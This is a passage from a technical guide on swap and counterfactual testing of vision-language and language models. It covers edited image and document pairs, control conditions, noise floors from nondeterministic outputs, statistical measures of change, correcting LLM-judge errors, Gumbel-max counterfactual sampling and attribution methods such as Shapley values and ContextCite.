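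Real results can be much more lopsided than the example. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used 197 pairs of images, each with an ordinary image and an edited version that changed a familiar number, such as an ostrich with a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary images and 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it repeated the original number after the edit. The model would score 70% on a benchmark of only the ordinary images, but it was right on both images in at most 3% of pairs.

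### Making the pairs

Natural pairs consist of two existing images with different correct answers to the same question, like the photographs that Goyal and colleagues matched in 2017. The images contain no traces of editing, but they differ in many ways besides the answer. Two patients' X-rays, for example, will also differ in body size, position and exposure, and a model may respond to any of these.

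Minimal edits get around this by changing only the relevant detail. The pairs in *CounterCount* (2026) differ in the number of ears, legs, wheels or similar parts, while the viewpoint, background and lighting stay the same. People then check the counts, which is essential. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini to edit images, then had two people label the results without knowing the intended answers. They kept an image only if both people chose the intended answer and found the picture good enough. They kept 510 of 936 edits overall, including about 90% of those to an animal's color or a road sign's shape but only 36% of those to the number of legs. Without this check, a model that correctly counted four legs in a failed edit would have been marked wrong.

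Editing can also leave traces. If the originals come from a camera and the contrasts from an image generator, a model might respond to the difference in texture rather than to the legs. Wang and colleagues therefore had Gemini produce or redraw the originals as well. Wholly generated pairs give the tester more control, but Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Seeing What Is Actually There* that image generators have learned biases of their own. Photographs from the web carry a different risk, since they may have been in the model's training data.

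Reflecting an image is easy and keeps most of the picture intact. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes flipping images horizontally and swapping "left" and "right" in the answers. Models were about equally accurate on both versions. The researchers kept only the pairs for which the model answered both versions correctly. That suits their study of the model's internal workings, but it means the same pairs can't be used to estimate how often models fail. Reflection can also change more than intended. Flipping a chest X-ray moves fluid from the left lung to the right, but it also moves the heart to the wrong side and reverses any lettering.

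Medical images allow a more exact kind of edit when a patient has had two types of scan. Sun and colleagues took aligned brain scans, I₁ and I₂, from two MRI settings that show tissue with different contrast, and combined them:

C = (1 − M) ⊙ I₁ + M ⊙ I₂

M is 1 inside the tumor and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. The result has the tumor from one scan and the surrounding brain from the other. The model has to detect the mismatch, not diagnose the patient. The patient, the slice and the tumor's shape stay the same, but the model could also detect the edit from an abrupt edge around the tumor.

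### Controls and wrong features

When an answer changes after a swap, the tester still needs to check whether the intended difference caused the change. Swapping in an identical copy should leave the answer unchanged. If it doesn't, the cause may be run-to-run variation (covered in "Deciding whether the output really changed") or the way the software handles the file. Editing an irrelevant feature should also leave the answer unchanged, while editing the relevant feature should produce a particular new answer.

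*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) uses a good version of this design, though it swaps the model's internal record of an image rather than the image itself. The correct answer is a count that depends on one quarter of the picture. The controls include a record copied from the same image and a record of an image with a color changed in a different quarter, which doesn't affect the count. Two other edits change the correct count, each to a different number. If the swap merely disrupts the model, the model might give one new count by luck, but it is less likely to give both.

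These controls can expose a system that relies on the wrong feature. For example, a tester might check the brightness detector from the four-image example and two other X-ray systems that have each learned a shortcut. The watermark detector answers "yes" when an image has a teaching archive's watermark, because most of the archive's images show disease. The marker detector answers "yes" when an image has the marker of a hospital that treats very sick patients. The tester starts with a bright X-ray that has the watermark, the hospital's marker and fluid around the lung, so all three systems correctly answer "yes", as does a reliable image reader.

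| Change to the image | Correct answer | Image reader | Brightness detector | Watermark detector | Marker detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical copy) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Darken it | yes | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
| Erase the watermark | yes | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| Replace the hospital marker | yes | yes | yes | yes | **no** |
| Remove only the fluid | no | no | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** |
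| Use a dark, unmarked X-ray of a healthy patient | no | no | no | no | no |

The bold answers are wrong. All four systems pass the last comparison, a natural pair in which everything changes. Removing only the fluid catches all three shortcuts, and would also catch ones the tester hasn't thought of, because the shortcut features stay in place. The irrelevant edits then identify which shortcut each system uses. They should be made with the same software as the relevant edit and alter the input about as much. Otherwise a system that responds to traces of editing could pass.

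### Replacing the object in the question

A model can also use the rest of a scene as a shortcut. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Seeing without Looking* using POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether a photograph contains a certain object. The seven open models they tested scored 94–98% with the photographs and 50–57% with a black picture, so a removal test would suggest that POPE measures vision well.

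The researchers then took questions whose correct answer was "yes" and had Gemini replace the object with something unrelated, leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. After they discarded failed edits, 117 images remained. The correct answer was now always "no", but the six models they report said "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases.

| Model | "Yes" after the object was replaced | "Yes" to absent objects in unedited photographs |
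|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 63% | 4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 50% | 12% |
| InternVL3-8B | 37% | 2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 35% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34% | 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 27% | 1% |

The right-hand column comes from a separate run in which the models could also answer "unknown", so the comparison is rough. But a general habit of saying "yes" can't explain a gap this large. The most likely explanation is that the scene still suggested the missing object.

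Lan and colleagues also blacked out the object. When they blacked out only its pixels, the models still answered "yes" in 67–94% of cases. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because a black shape with the outline of a dog is a fairly good sign that there was a dog. When they blacked out a whole rectangle around the object, which hides the outline, the rate fell to 44–84%.

The models had responded to the swap more than their answers suggest. To measure this, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

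Δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

The model prefers "yes" whenever Δ is above zero. Replacing the object reduced the average Δ from 4.56 to 1.05, which lowers the typical odds of "yes" from about 96 to 1 to about 3 to 1. The average probability of "yes" fell from 0.93 to 0.60. So in many cases support for "yes" weakened a great deal even though the answer stayed the same. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that in about half the cases where Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the familiar number, a probe could find the correct one at an intermediate stage of the network ("Following the input's effect through the model").

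An unchanged answer is thus a failure to respond correctly, but it doesn't prove that the model ignored the change. It is less certain how much of the weakening came from the missing object, because Lan and colleagues didn't replace objects that the questions never mentioned. Doing so would have shown how much editing alone disturbs the models.

### Swapping the part named in the question

GroundBench keeps the image fixed and swaps words in the prompt. A picture of a washing machine, for example, may show a door to pull and a button to push. The prompt names one of these parts, and the model has to choose the action. Few of the first 247 swaps were informative, so Sattigeri searched for objects with parts that call for different actions and ended up with 74 pairs from 32 objects.

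GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 gave the right action for the newly named part in 66%, 84% and 86% of pairs, respectively. They gave the original part's action in only 8%, 0% and 7%. But GPT-5 got all nine pairs wrong when the correct action changed from pushing to lifting, and in five of them it gave the original part's action. Sattigeri notes that GPT-5 hardly ever chose the "lift" label in the study, so a bias against that label may be part of the cause.

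The high scores also provide little evidence that the models looked at the parts. A part's name often gives away the action, since people push buttons and pull drawers. On a separate set of 19 objects, when the prompt named the part, GPT-5 chose the right action for 13 with the image and 17 without it. When the prompt gave the part's location but not its name, GPT-5 got 10 right, the same as always choosing the most common action. GPT-4o mini fits this explanation less well, because in one version of the test it got 16 right with the image and 9 without it.

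Sattigeri acknowledges that he didn't run the 74 pairs without images, that each model answered each prompt only once, and that the samples are small. The 95% interval for GPT-5's 86% runs from 75% to 96%. Still, the swap does show that the models' answers depended on the name in the prompt.

### Pictures that contradict expectations

Many swap tests use pictures that break a familiar rule, because the tester can predict what the wrong answer will be. Sun and colleagues label each response correct, biased or other. A biased response states what is usually true of such an object. GPT-5's accuracy averaged 78.3% on ordinary images and 46.7% on altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. Nearly all the errors on altered images were biased, so the models weren't just confused by strange pictures. For GPT-5, 51.3% of responses to these images were biased and 2.0% were labeled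 other.

These figures come from a stress test in which the prompts drew attention to what is usually true before asking about the image. Both models date from 2025. Showing the ordinary and altered images together raised GPT-5's accuracy by 7.8 points but Claude Sonnet 4's by only 0.7. An enlarged view of the relevant area helped Claude Sonnet 4 more, raising its accuracy by 11.8 points.

A wrong answer about an altered image could mean that the model fails to detect the change, or that it detects the change but still gives the answer that would usually be correct. Wang and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by putting 16 solved examples in the prompt, which raised Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy by 27.2 points on altered images and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The model evidently had much of the visual ability it needed. But about half of the examples were themselves altered images,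 so they also indicated that a test image might show something unusual, such as a five-legged dog. For the smaller Qwen3-VL-32B, the examples raised leg-counting accuracy by 32.6 points on altered animals but lowered it by 7 points on ordinary ones.

### Altered documents

The same method works on text. For each question about a scientific paper, Xu and colleagues changed the one fact in the paper that determined the answer, such as a value, a name or the direction of a result. They updated every other mention that depended on it and checked that the edited paper supported only the new answer. As controls, they paraphrased the key passage, deleted it, or inserted irrelevant text.

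They used these pairs to study on-policy distillation, a training method in which a small model writes its own answers and learns from a larger model's assessment of them. The small model here had 4 billion parameters.

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original paper | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Correct on the paraphrased paper | 48.7% | 51.9% |
| Correct on the paper with a changed fact | 44.5% | 39.2% |
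| Kept the old answer after the change (bypass) | 20.1% | 35.8% |
| Correctly declined after the fact was deleted | 22.0% | 14.4% |

Training modestly improved ordinary accuracy, but the swap shows that the model also came to rely less on the paper. Each bypass rate covers only originals that the model got right. As a share of all questions, bypass rose from about 10% before training to 19% after. The paraphrase results rule out a general difficulty with rewritten papers as the explanation. Bypass also rose most, by about 20 points, on the questions where the model had most strongly favored the old answer before seeing any paper, compared with about 5 points where it had favored that answer least.

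Edit quality matters as much for text as for images. Mechanically replacing a name can leave a document that makes no sense, which may make a model less likely to follow it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites earlier work in which models followed fluent, fully rewritten documents 96% of the time. It also cites a finding that, in over 60% of cases, adding an unrelated passage made models stop giving answers they had learned. Without an irrelevant insertion as a control, a tester could easily mistake this kind of disturbance for a response to the changed fact.

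Suppose a prompt contains an image of a cat and a document describing a dog, and the model answers "dog". It may have followed the document, or it may just tend to answer "dog". *The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) separates these explanations by adding the reverse case, an image of a dog with a document about a cat. A model that follows documents now answers "cat", while one that favors "dog" gives the same answer again. LLaVA-1.6 followed the document in 40.9% of such pairs and gave the same answer both times in 40.6%. InternVL3 mostly followed the image but still repeated its answer in 32.8% of pairs. A test that used only one prompt from each pair would have counted these repeated answers as following the image or the document, depending on which prompt it used.

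### When keeping the old answer is reasonable

A model shouldn't believe everything it reads. If an altered document gives Lyon as the capital of France, answering "Paris" may be the better response. Bayes' rule describes how background knowledge and new evidence should combine:

odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of the evidence

Suppose a model's odds for Paris over Lyon as the capital of France are a million to one before it reads a document that names Lyon, and the document is a thousand times more likely to name Lyon if Lyon really is the capital. Paris is still favored by a thousand to one, so keeping the old answer is reasonable. Now suppose the question is about the dose in a little-known drug trial, and the model favors 10 mg over 20 mg by only three to one. Equally strong evidence for 20 mg should move the odds to over 300 to one for 20 mg, so keeping the old answer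 would be a mistake.

Basavaraj and Chandel apply the same rule to conflicts between images and documents. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so they estimate how much weight a model gives each source when it has both, relative to its response to each source alone. Ideally both weights are 1. The smallest LLaVA model weighted documents 1.32 times as heavily as images, and InternVL3 weighted them only 0.68 times as heavily. The method allows for the fact that a badly blurred image should count for less than a clear document. It doesn't test whether the model should rely on either source, because it compares each weight with the model's own response to that source alone.

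Recent frontier models often accept a false document's answer to a question they can answer correctly without it. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) selected questions in health, psychology and economics that five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, could reliably answer, then supplied documents arguing for a wrong answer. In the multiple-choice version, the models adopted that answer in most cases, and only about a third of responses mentioned any conflict. In more realistic writing tasks, the models pointed out the conflict almost every time when the document was implausible, but only about a quarter of the time when it was very plausible. A swap test that checked only whether the answer matched the document would pass a model that adopted the wrong answer without mentioning the conflict.

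Whether the model should follow the swapped input depends on the instruction. Suppose a leaflet has been changed to give the wrong maximum dose. If a doctor asks, "What maximum dose does this leaflet give?", the model should report the leaflet's figure and ideally add that it looks wrong. If the doctor asks, "What is the maximum safe dose?", the model should weigh the leaflet against what it knows. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) mentions a method that makes this distinction explicit by presenting the document as a narrator's statement and asking for the narrator's view. For images, "How many legs are visible in this picture?" is clearer than "How many legs does a peacock have?", which could be about peacocks in general.

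Even when a clear instruction settles which answer is correct, the model may not give it. When Zhou and colleagues changed their question to "Count the legs of this animal", Qwen2.5-VL-3B kept the old number in 120 of the 132 pairs where it had been right at first. *Task Matters* (2025) reports a similar problem with text. On tasks that called for the answer in a supplied passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its background knowledge than when there was no contradiction. On tasks that called for the models' own knowledge, implausible passages lowered performance less than plausible ones, because the models disregarded them more easily.

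## Deciding whether the output really changed

A swap test counts an answer as changed when it differs from the answer to the original input. But a model can give different answers to the same input. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, point out that each response is a single draw from a range of possible responses. A difference between one response to the original input and one response to the altered input may therefore be due entirely to chance.

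Most of this randomness is deliberate. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program called a sampler picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero the sampler always picks the most probable token, so the output should be the same every time, but often it isn't. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent a Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. They were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because a server handles requests in batches whose size varies with traffic. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the total depend on that order.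 When the company's engineers kept the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

### The noise floor

The noise floor is how often the output changes when the tester reruns the same input. Suppose a model's answer changes in 20% of identical reruns and in 25% of runs with a swapped image. Only about 5 of those 25 percentage points can be attributed to the swap.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, at temperature zero, about 24% of gpt-4o-mini's outputs were distinct when the prompt stayed the same, and 57% when the researchers altered it. For llama3.1-8b, the figures were 9% and 27%. Anyone who reported only the figures for altered prompts would have attributed all the variation to the alterations, although some of it occurs when the prompt stays the same.

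The 5 points in the example are also uncertain. If they came from 100 reruns and 100 swaps, all independent, the 95% interval would run from about −7 to +17 points.

Subtracting the noise floor can even hide a real effect. Suppose a model answers "yes" half the time to the original image and always answers "yes" to the swapped one. Two runs on the original agree 50% of the time, and so do a run on the original and a run on the swap, so the difference is zero. The remedy is to rerun the swapped input as well. If the model gives answer a with probability pₐ on the original and qₐ on the swap, then

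(Σpₐ² + Σqₐ²)/2 − Σpₐqₐ = ½Σ(pₐ − qₐ)²

The left side is the average agreement within each input minus the agreement between the two inputs. The right side is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. In this example, agreement averages 75% within inputs and is 50% between them, so the probabilities changed.

Rerunning an identical prompt doesn't account for every irrelevant cause of change, because a meaningless edit can also shift a model's answers. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a small Llama model whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and then asked about "R.A. Fisher". Over 168,700 runs of each question, "yes" rose from 87.0% to 94.8%. One description of the experiment also gives the second question a different ending, so the dots may not be the only cause. With enough runs, almost any edit will produce a statistically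 significant change. Acharyya and colleagues therefore compare an altered prompt with several equivalent wordings, and count a change only if the altered prompt's "yes" rate is far enough from the closest rate among those wordings. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a similar control for images, in which the editing software redraws a picture with no change requested.

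### Ways to measure a change

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of questions for which the model gives the same answer to both inputs. It misses changes in confidence that don't change the answer, like those Lan and colleagues found when they replaced objects in photographs.

The change in the probability of an answer, P(a | x′) − P(a | x), would catch this. To estimate it, the tester needs either the model's token probabilities or many reruns. This measure misses changes among the other answers, since "pneumonia" could stay at 40% while the rest of the probability moves from "fluid" to "tumor". The probabilities also vary between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this variation is negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, so the tester needs to measure the variation on the same input before attributing a shift from 0.50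 to 0.52 to the changed input.

A distance between answer distributions compares the probabilities of all the answers at once. One such distance is ½Σ|pₐ − qₐ|, where pₐ and qₐ are the probabilities of answer a under the two inputs. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. It doesn't show which answer became more likely or whether it should have. Estimates from a few runs are also usually too high when the real distance is small. If a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability on both inputs, two sets of ten runs will be about 0.18 apart on average, though the true distance is zero.

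Cramér's V summarizes a table that counts how often each answer occurs under each condition:

V = √(χ² / (n(k − 1)))

Here χ² measures how far the counts are from those expected if the condition made no difference, n is the number of outputs, and k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. V runs from 0 (no association) to 1. Because V uses only totals, it misses changes that cancel out. If a model answers "left" for 50 images and "right" for 50, and reverses every answer when the images are flipped, V is 0.

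Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing a feature of the input, such as the distance to the next car, reduces uncertainty about the answer. It doesn't measure whether the answer is right, so a model that reliably brakes on clear roads and speeds up near obstacles scores as high as one that drives well. Small samples also tend to produce values above zero by chance, so testers shuffle the feature among the inputs many times and check how often the shuffled data score as high as the real data.

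### Comparing free text

Two responses can differ in wording but not in meaning. Rauba and colleagues give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". If the question has a short answer, the tester can extract that answer from each response and ignore the rest. Otherwise the tester needs some measure of how similar the responses are in meaning.

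Rauba and colleagues sample several responses to the original input and several to the altered one, then convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They calculate how similar the original responses are to one another and how similar they are to the altered responses, and measure the gap between these two sets of similarities. To test whether chance could explain the gap, they repeatedly shuffle all the responses into two groups and recalculate it. If few shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, changing the input probably changed the output.

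This method detects only differences that appear in the embeddings, and its results vary with the embedding model. For example, "There is fluid" and "There is no fluid" are opposite diagnoses but may have similar embeddings.

Another option is to have a second language model judge whether the meaning changed. The judge's errors then affect the result. Its sensitivity is the share of real changes it catches, and its specificity is the share of unchanged pairs it correctly calls unchanged. The rate it reports is

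reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the meaning really changes in 20% of identical reruns and 20% of swaps, so the swap has no effect. The judge's sensitivity is 90% for both, but its specificity is 95% for reruns and 85% for swaps, perhaps because unchanged answers about different images vary more in wording. The judge will report changes in 22% of reruns and 30% of swaps, an apparent effect of 8 percentage points.

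*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates on examples that people have also labeled. The tester can then correct the reported rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives 20% for both, but only if the tester uses separate error rates for reruns and swaps. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions, where the judges were much less reliable for one model's answers than for the other's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence.

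### The driving battery

De Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) ran into many of these problems in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, which tested whether vision-language models use the image when they control a simulated car. They couldn't tell from driving scores, because a rule that always slowed down, without any image, crashed in 3% of episodes, while a scripted controller that knew the other cars' true positions crashed in 38%.

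The researchers took 144 frames and asked each model to choose left, right, straight, slow or stop. They then repeated the prompt under seven other conditions:

1. the same frame again, to measure the noise floor;
2. a plain gray image, to test whether the model reads the image at all;
3. random colored pixels, to test whether it uses any of the content;
4. another frame from the same scenario, to test whether it uses this frame in particular;
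5. a frame from a different scenario, to test whether it uses the type of scene;
6. no image, to test whether the prompt alone is enough;
7. the frame reflected across the road, which should exchange left and right.

They also calculated the mutual information between the model's action and the distance to the car ahead. These are the results for four of the five models that they ran through an online service:

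| Model | Changed on identical rerun | Changed on gray image | Difference | Cramér's V | Information about distance | Left and right exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2% | 60% | 58 points | 0.50 | 0.41 bits | 0 of 50 |
| Cosmos3 | 13% | 78% | 65 points | 0.56 | 0.20 bits | 0 of 13 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100 points | 0.71 | 0.03 bits | never chose either |
| Kimi-K3 | 79% | 77% | −2 points | 0.30 | 0.12 bits | 9 of 40 |

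MiniCPM has the largest difference but seems to use almost nothing on the road. It chose "stop" for every gray image and "slow" for 142 of the 144 real frames, so it was mostly detecting whether there was a road. Qwen2.5 responded to distance. The car ahead was typically 5 meters away when it chose "stop", 27 when it chose "slow" and 33 when it chose "left". But it never chose "right" for any image, so its "left" probably just meant that the road was clear, which only the reflection test revealed.

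When De Curtò and colleagues reran Kimi-K3 on identical images, it repeated its answer only 21% of the time. Without that rerun, the fact that 77% of its answers changed when gray images replaced the road images would have looked like strong evidence that it used the road images. They concluded that the model acted at random with respect to the image, at least with the settings they used.

That conclusion is fair for the road frames but less certain for the gray ones. Two random picks from five equally likely actions would agree 20% of the time, so Kimi-K3's choices on road frames were close to random. But an evenly random choice would match any second answer about 20% of the time, even if the model always stopped when the image was gray. The difference of −2 points therefore doesn't rule out an effect of the gray image. The highly significant V of 0.30 suggests that the mix of actions did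 vary between conditions.

### Refusals and unreadable replies

For another model in the driving study, the gray image affected whether the model gave a usable reply, but there was no sign that it affected which action the model chose. The software couldn't interpret the model's reply as an action for 54 of the 144 gray images, compared with only one of the real frames. V was 0.46 with these replies included, but fell to 0 when the researchers compared only the readable decisions.

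A refusal creates the same problem in a removal test. Testers should report one comparison that includes every reply and another that includes only actual answers. When every reply is included, a formatting failure can be counted as a changed answer. Limiting the comparison to actual answers leaves out failures that matter in practice, and the result can be misleading if the model would have answered differently in the missing cases.

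The tester's settings cause some failures. With a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply, the two Kimi models ran out of tokens while reasoning, before reaching an answer, on 64% and 60% of calls. A higher limit and a required output format reduced these rates to 28% and 0.7%.

### Rerunning with the same random draws

All these measures compare what a model tends to do with each input. They don't show how one particular response would have changed if the input had been different. For example, if a model said "yes" to an X-ray partly because of random sampling, these measures don't show whether it would have said "yes" to a different X-ray with the same random draws.

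Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, answer this by reusing the random numbers from the original run. They use a method called Gumbel-max sampling. For each possible token t, the sampler draws a random number Uₜ from a bell-like but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution. It adds this to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total:

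chosen token = argmaxₜ (log pₜ + Uₜ)

This method picks each token with exactly its assigned probability. Suppose "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has 0.4, and the draws are 0.2 and 0.5. The totals are −0.31 and −0.42, so the model outputs "yes". A different X-ray changes both probabilities to 0.5. With the same draws, the totals become −0.49 and −0.19, so the output changes to "no". Among all draws that produce "yes" for the first X-ray, one in six would produce "no" for the second. An ordinary rerun on the second X-ray, with fresh draws, would produce "no" half the time.

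Chatzi and colleagues tried this on a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds treasure and loses everything. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest with the same draws. The story began the same way, but it ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love. The draws hadn't changed, so the new name must have caused the new ending. (Restarting partway through like this takes more than setting the same random seed, because each draw has to line up with its original position in the text.)

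Different samplers can have the same probabilities and still give different answers about what would have happened. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four outcomes. Their probabilities are 25%, 25%, 30% and 20% originally, and 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% after an intervention. A simple sampler lays the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks a random point. Outcome 2 originally occupies the stretch from 0.25 to 0.5. After the intervention, that stretch belongs to outcome 3 if the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, but to outcome 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. The two samplers give each outcome the same probability as each other, both before and after the intervention, so no number of runs could distinguish them, and Oberst and Sontag write that such assumptions about the sampler "cannot be tested by data".

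Gumbel-max sampling rules out the switch to outcome 3 because it never replaces the original outcome with one that has become less likely relative to it. This is sensible, but the tester has to assume it, since they can't inspect the system's sampler. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to infer suitable draws from a finished text, but only by assuming the Gumbel method. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) adds that the method always makes the original token more likely in the alternative case, which favors the conclusion that little would have changed.

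Testers who run a model themselves are in a better position because they can choose the sampler. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that the default sampler in PyTorch, a popular software library, already uses the Gumbel method. When they compared different models using shared draws, they needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. Shared draws should also help when comparing two inputs. But rerunning the same input with the same draws gives the same output, apart from rounding effects, so testers can't compare a change rate measured this way with an ordinary noise floor.

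### How much evidence there really is

Running the same questions under every condition also makes a comparison more precise, because each condition then includes the same hard questions. In the example with the 20% noise floor, suppose the tester runs each of 100 questions twice with the original image and once with the swapped one. The comparison depends only on the questions where the swap changed the answer and the rerun didn't, or the reverse. A 5-point difference could mean that only the swap changed the answer on 5 questions and only the rerun did on none, or that the counts were 25 and 20. If the swap had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 0 would occur about 6% of the time, but one at least as uneven as 25 to 20 would occur more than half the time.

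Several questions about one image or document don't count as fully independent evidence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns that published error margins for reading tests are probably too narrow for this reason. If each source has m questions and their results have correlation ρ, then n questions are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten questions on each of ten X-rays and a correlation of 0.5, 100 questions are worth about 18. Repeated runs of one question have the same limitation. A common solution is to calculate the error margin by resampling whole sources, as *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* does with images.

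Running many tests creates the opposite danger, because some will look significant by chance. Rauba and colleagues told nine models to act as eight different characters, such as a doctor or a comedian, and measured whether the responses to a medical question changed. Of the 72 results, 18 were significant at the usual 5% level, whereas chance alone would produce three or four. They recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Here that would require a p-value below 0.0007, which at most two of the 18 could meet.

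### When nothing changes

Suppose a tester swaps the image in 100 independent trials and the answer never changes. If the true rate of change is r, the chance of seeing no changes is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when r is about 3%. So the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 trials without a change.

If the 100 trials were ten questions run ten times each, and each question always gave the same result, they would count as only ten trials, and the limit would be about 26%. Noise makes small effects even harder to rule out. When a model changes its answer on 20% of identical reruns, a tester needs roughly 2,900 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 3 percentage points.

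A null result also applies only to the prompt that produced it. In the driving study, replacing the road image with a gray one changed the action chosen by SmolVLM, a small open model, 11% of the time with the standard prompt, 53% with a shorter prompt, and 0% with a prompt that included worked examples. A tester who tried only the prompt with worked examples might have concluded that the model couldn't use the image.

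The test must also be able to detect dependence. De Curtò and colleagues checked this with a simple image-processing program, which estimated the distance to the car ahead to within 9 centimeters on average and correctly swapped left and right in every mirrored frame. When six vision-language models then failed to meet the study's standard for using the same scenes, the researchers could rule out a lack of information in the images as the cause.

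## Finding which part of the input mattered

In the X-ray example, the tester erased a watermark and replaced a hospital's marker because they already suspected those features. Often nobody knows which part of an image or document to suspect, but attribution methods can still be used. The tester divides the input into parts, such as regions, sentences or documents, changes some of them while leaving the rest alone, and scores each part by its effect on the answer.

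The tester usually generates one answer from the whole input and keeps it fixed. Let N be the set of all n parts of the input, and let v(S) be the log probability that the model gives this answer when the input contains only the parts in S. Because the model doesn't sample a new answer each time, its randomness hardly affects the scores. But the tester needs these log probabilities, and *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that commercial services typically don't provide them in full. Without them, the tester has to rerun the model many times instead.

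### Removing a part or keeping only that part

Leave-one-out removes each part in turn. The score for part i is

v(N) − v(N \ {i})

where N \ {i} is everything except part i. This takes n + 1 calls to the model, one for the complete input and one for each part. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means that removing the part halved the answer's probability.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two measures for checking whether a chosen set of words R explains a classifier's prediction. They use p(S), the probability of the predicted class when the text contains only the words in S:

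comprehensiveness = p(N) − p(N \ R)

sufficiency = p(N) − p(R)

Comprehensiveness is the loss from removing R, and sufficiency is the loss from keeping only R. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency, because a low value means that R alone nearly restores the prediction. Computing both takes three model calls, but the tester must already have a candidate for R. If a method ranks all the words instead, the tester can repeat the calculation with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% and average the results. The equivalent tests for images are called deletion and insertion. Deletion blanks out the highest-ranked regions first, while insertion starts with a blank or blurred picture and restores those regions first.

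### Averaging over combinations

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine adding the parts to an empty input one at a time and noting how much v rises when part i joins. The Shapley value of part i is its average rise over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out part i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the effect of the whole input. Calculating them exactly takes 2ⁿ calls. This is practical for a handful of retrieved documents, as in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), since six documents take 64 calls. A text with 98 sentences would take about 3 × 10²⁹ calls.

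A linear surrogate needs far fewer. It is a simple formula that the tester fits to the model's behavior:

predicted v = b + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it isn't, and the weight wᵢ is the part's score. LIME, a method from 2016, removes random sets of features and fits the formula to the results, giving more influence to inputs that stay close to the original. Kernel SHAP is a version of LIME that estimates Shapley values. It sets the influence of an input that keeps k of the n parts to (n − 1) / [C(n, k) k (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts from n.

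Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted this approach to documents:

1. Generate a response and split the document into sentences.
2. Make 32 or more versions of the document, keeping each sentence with probability ½.
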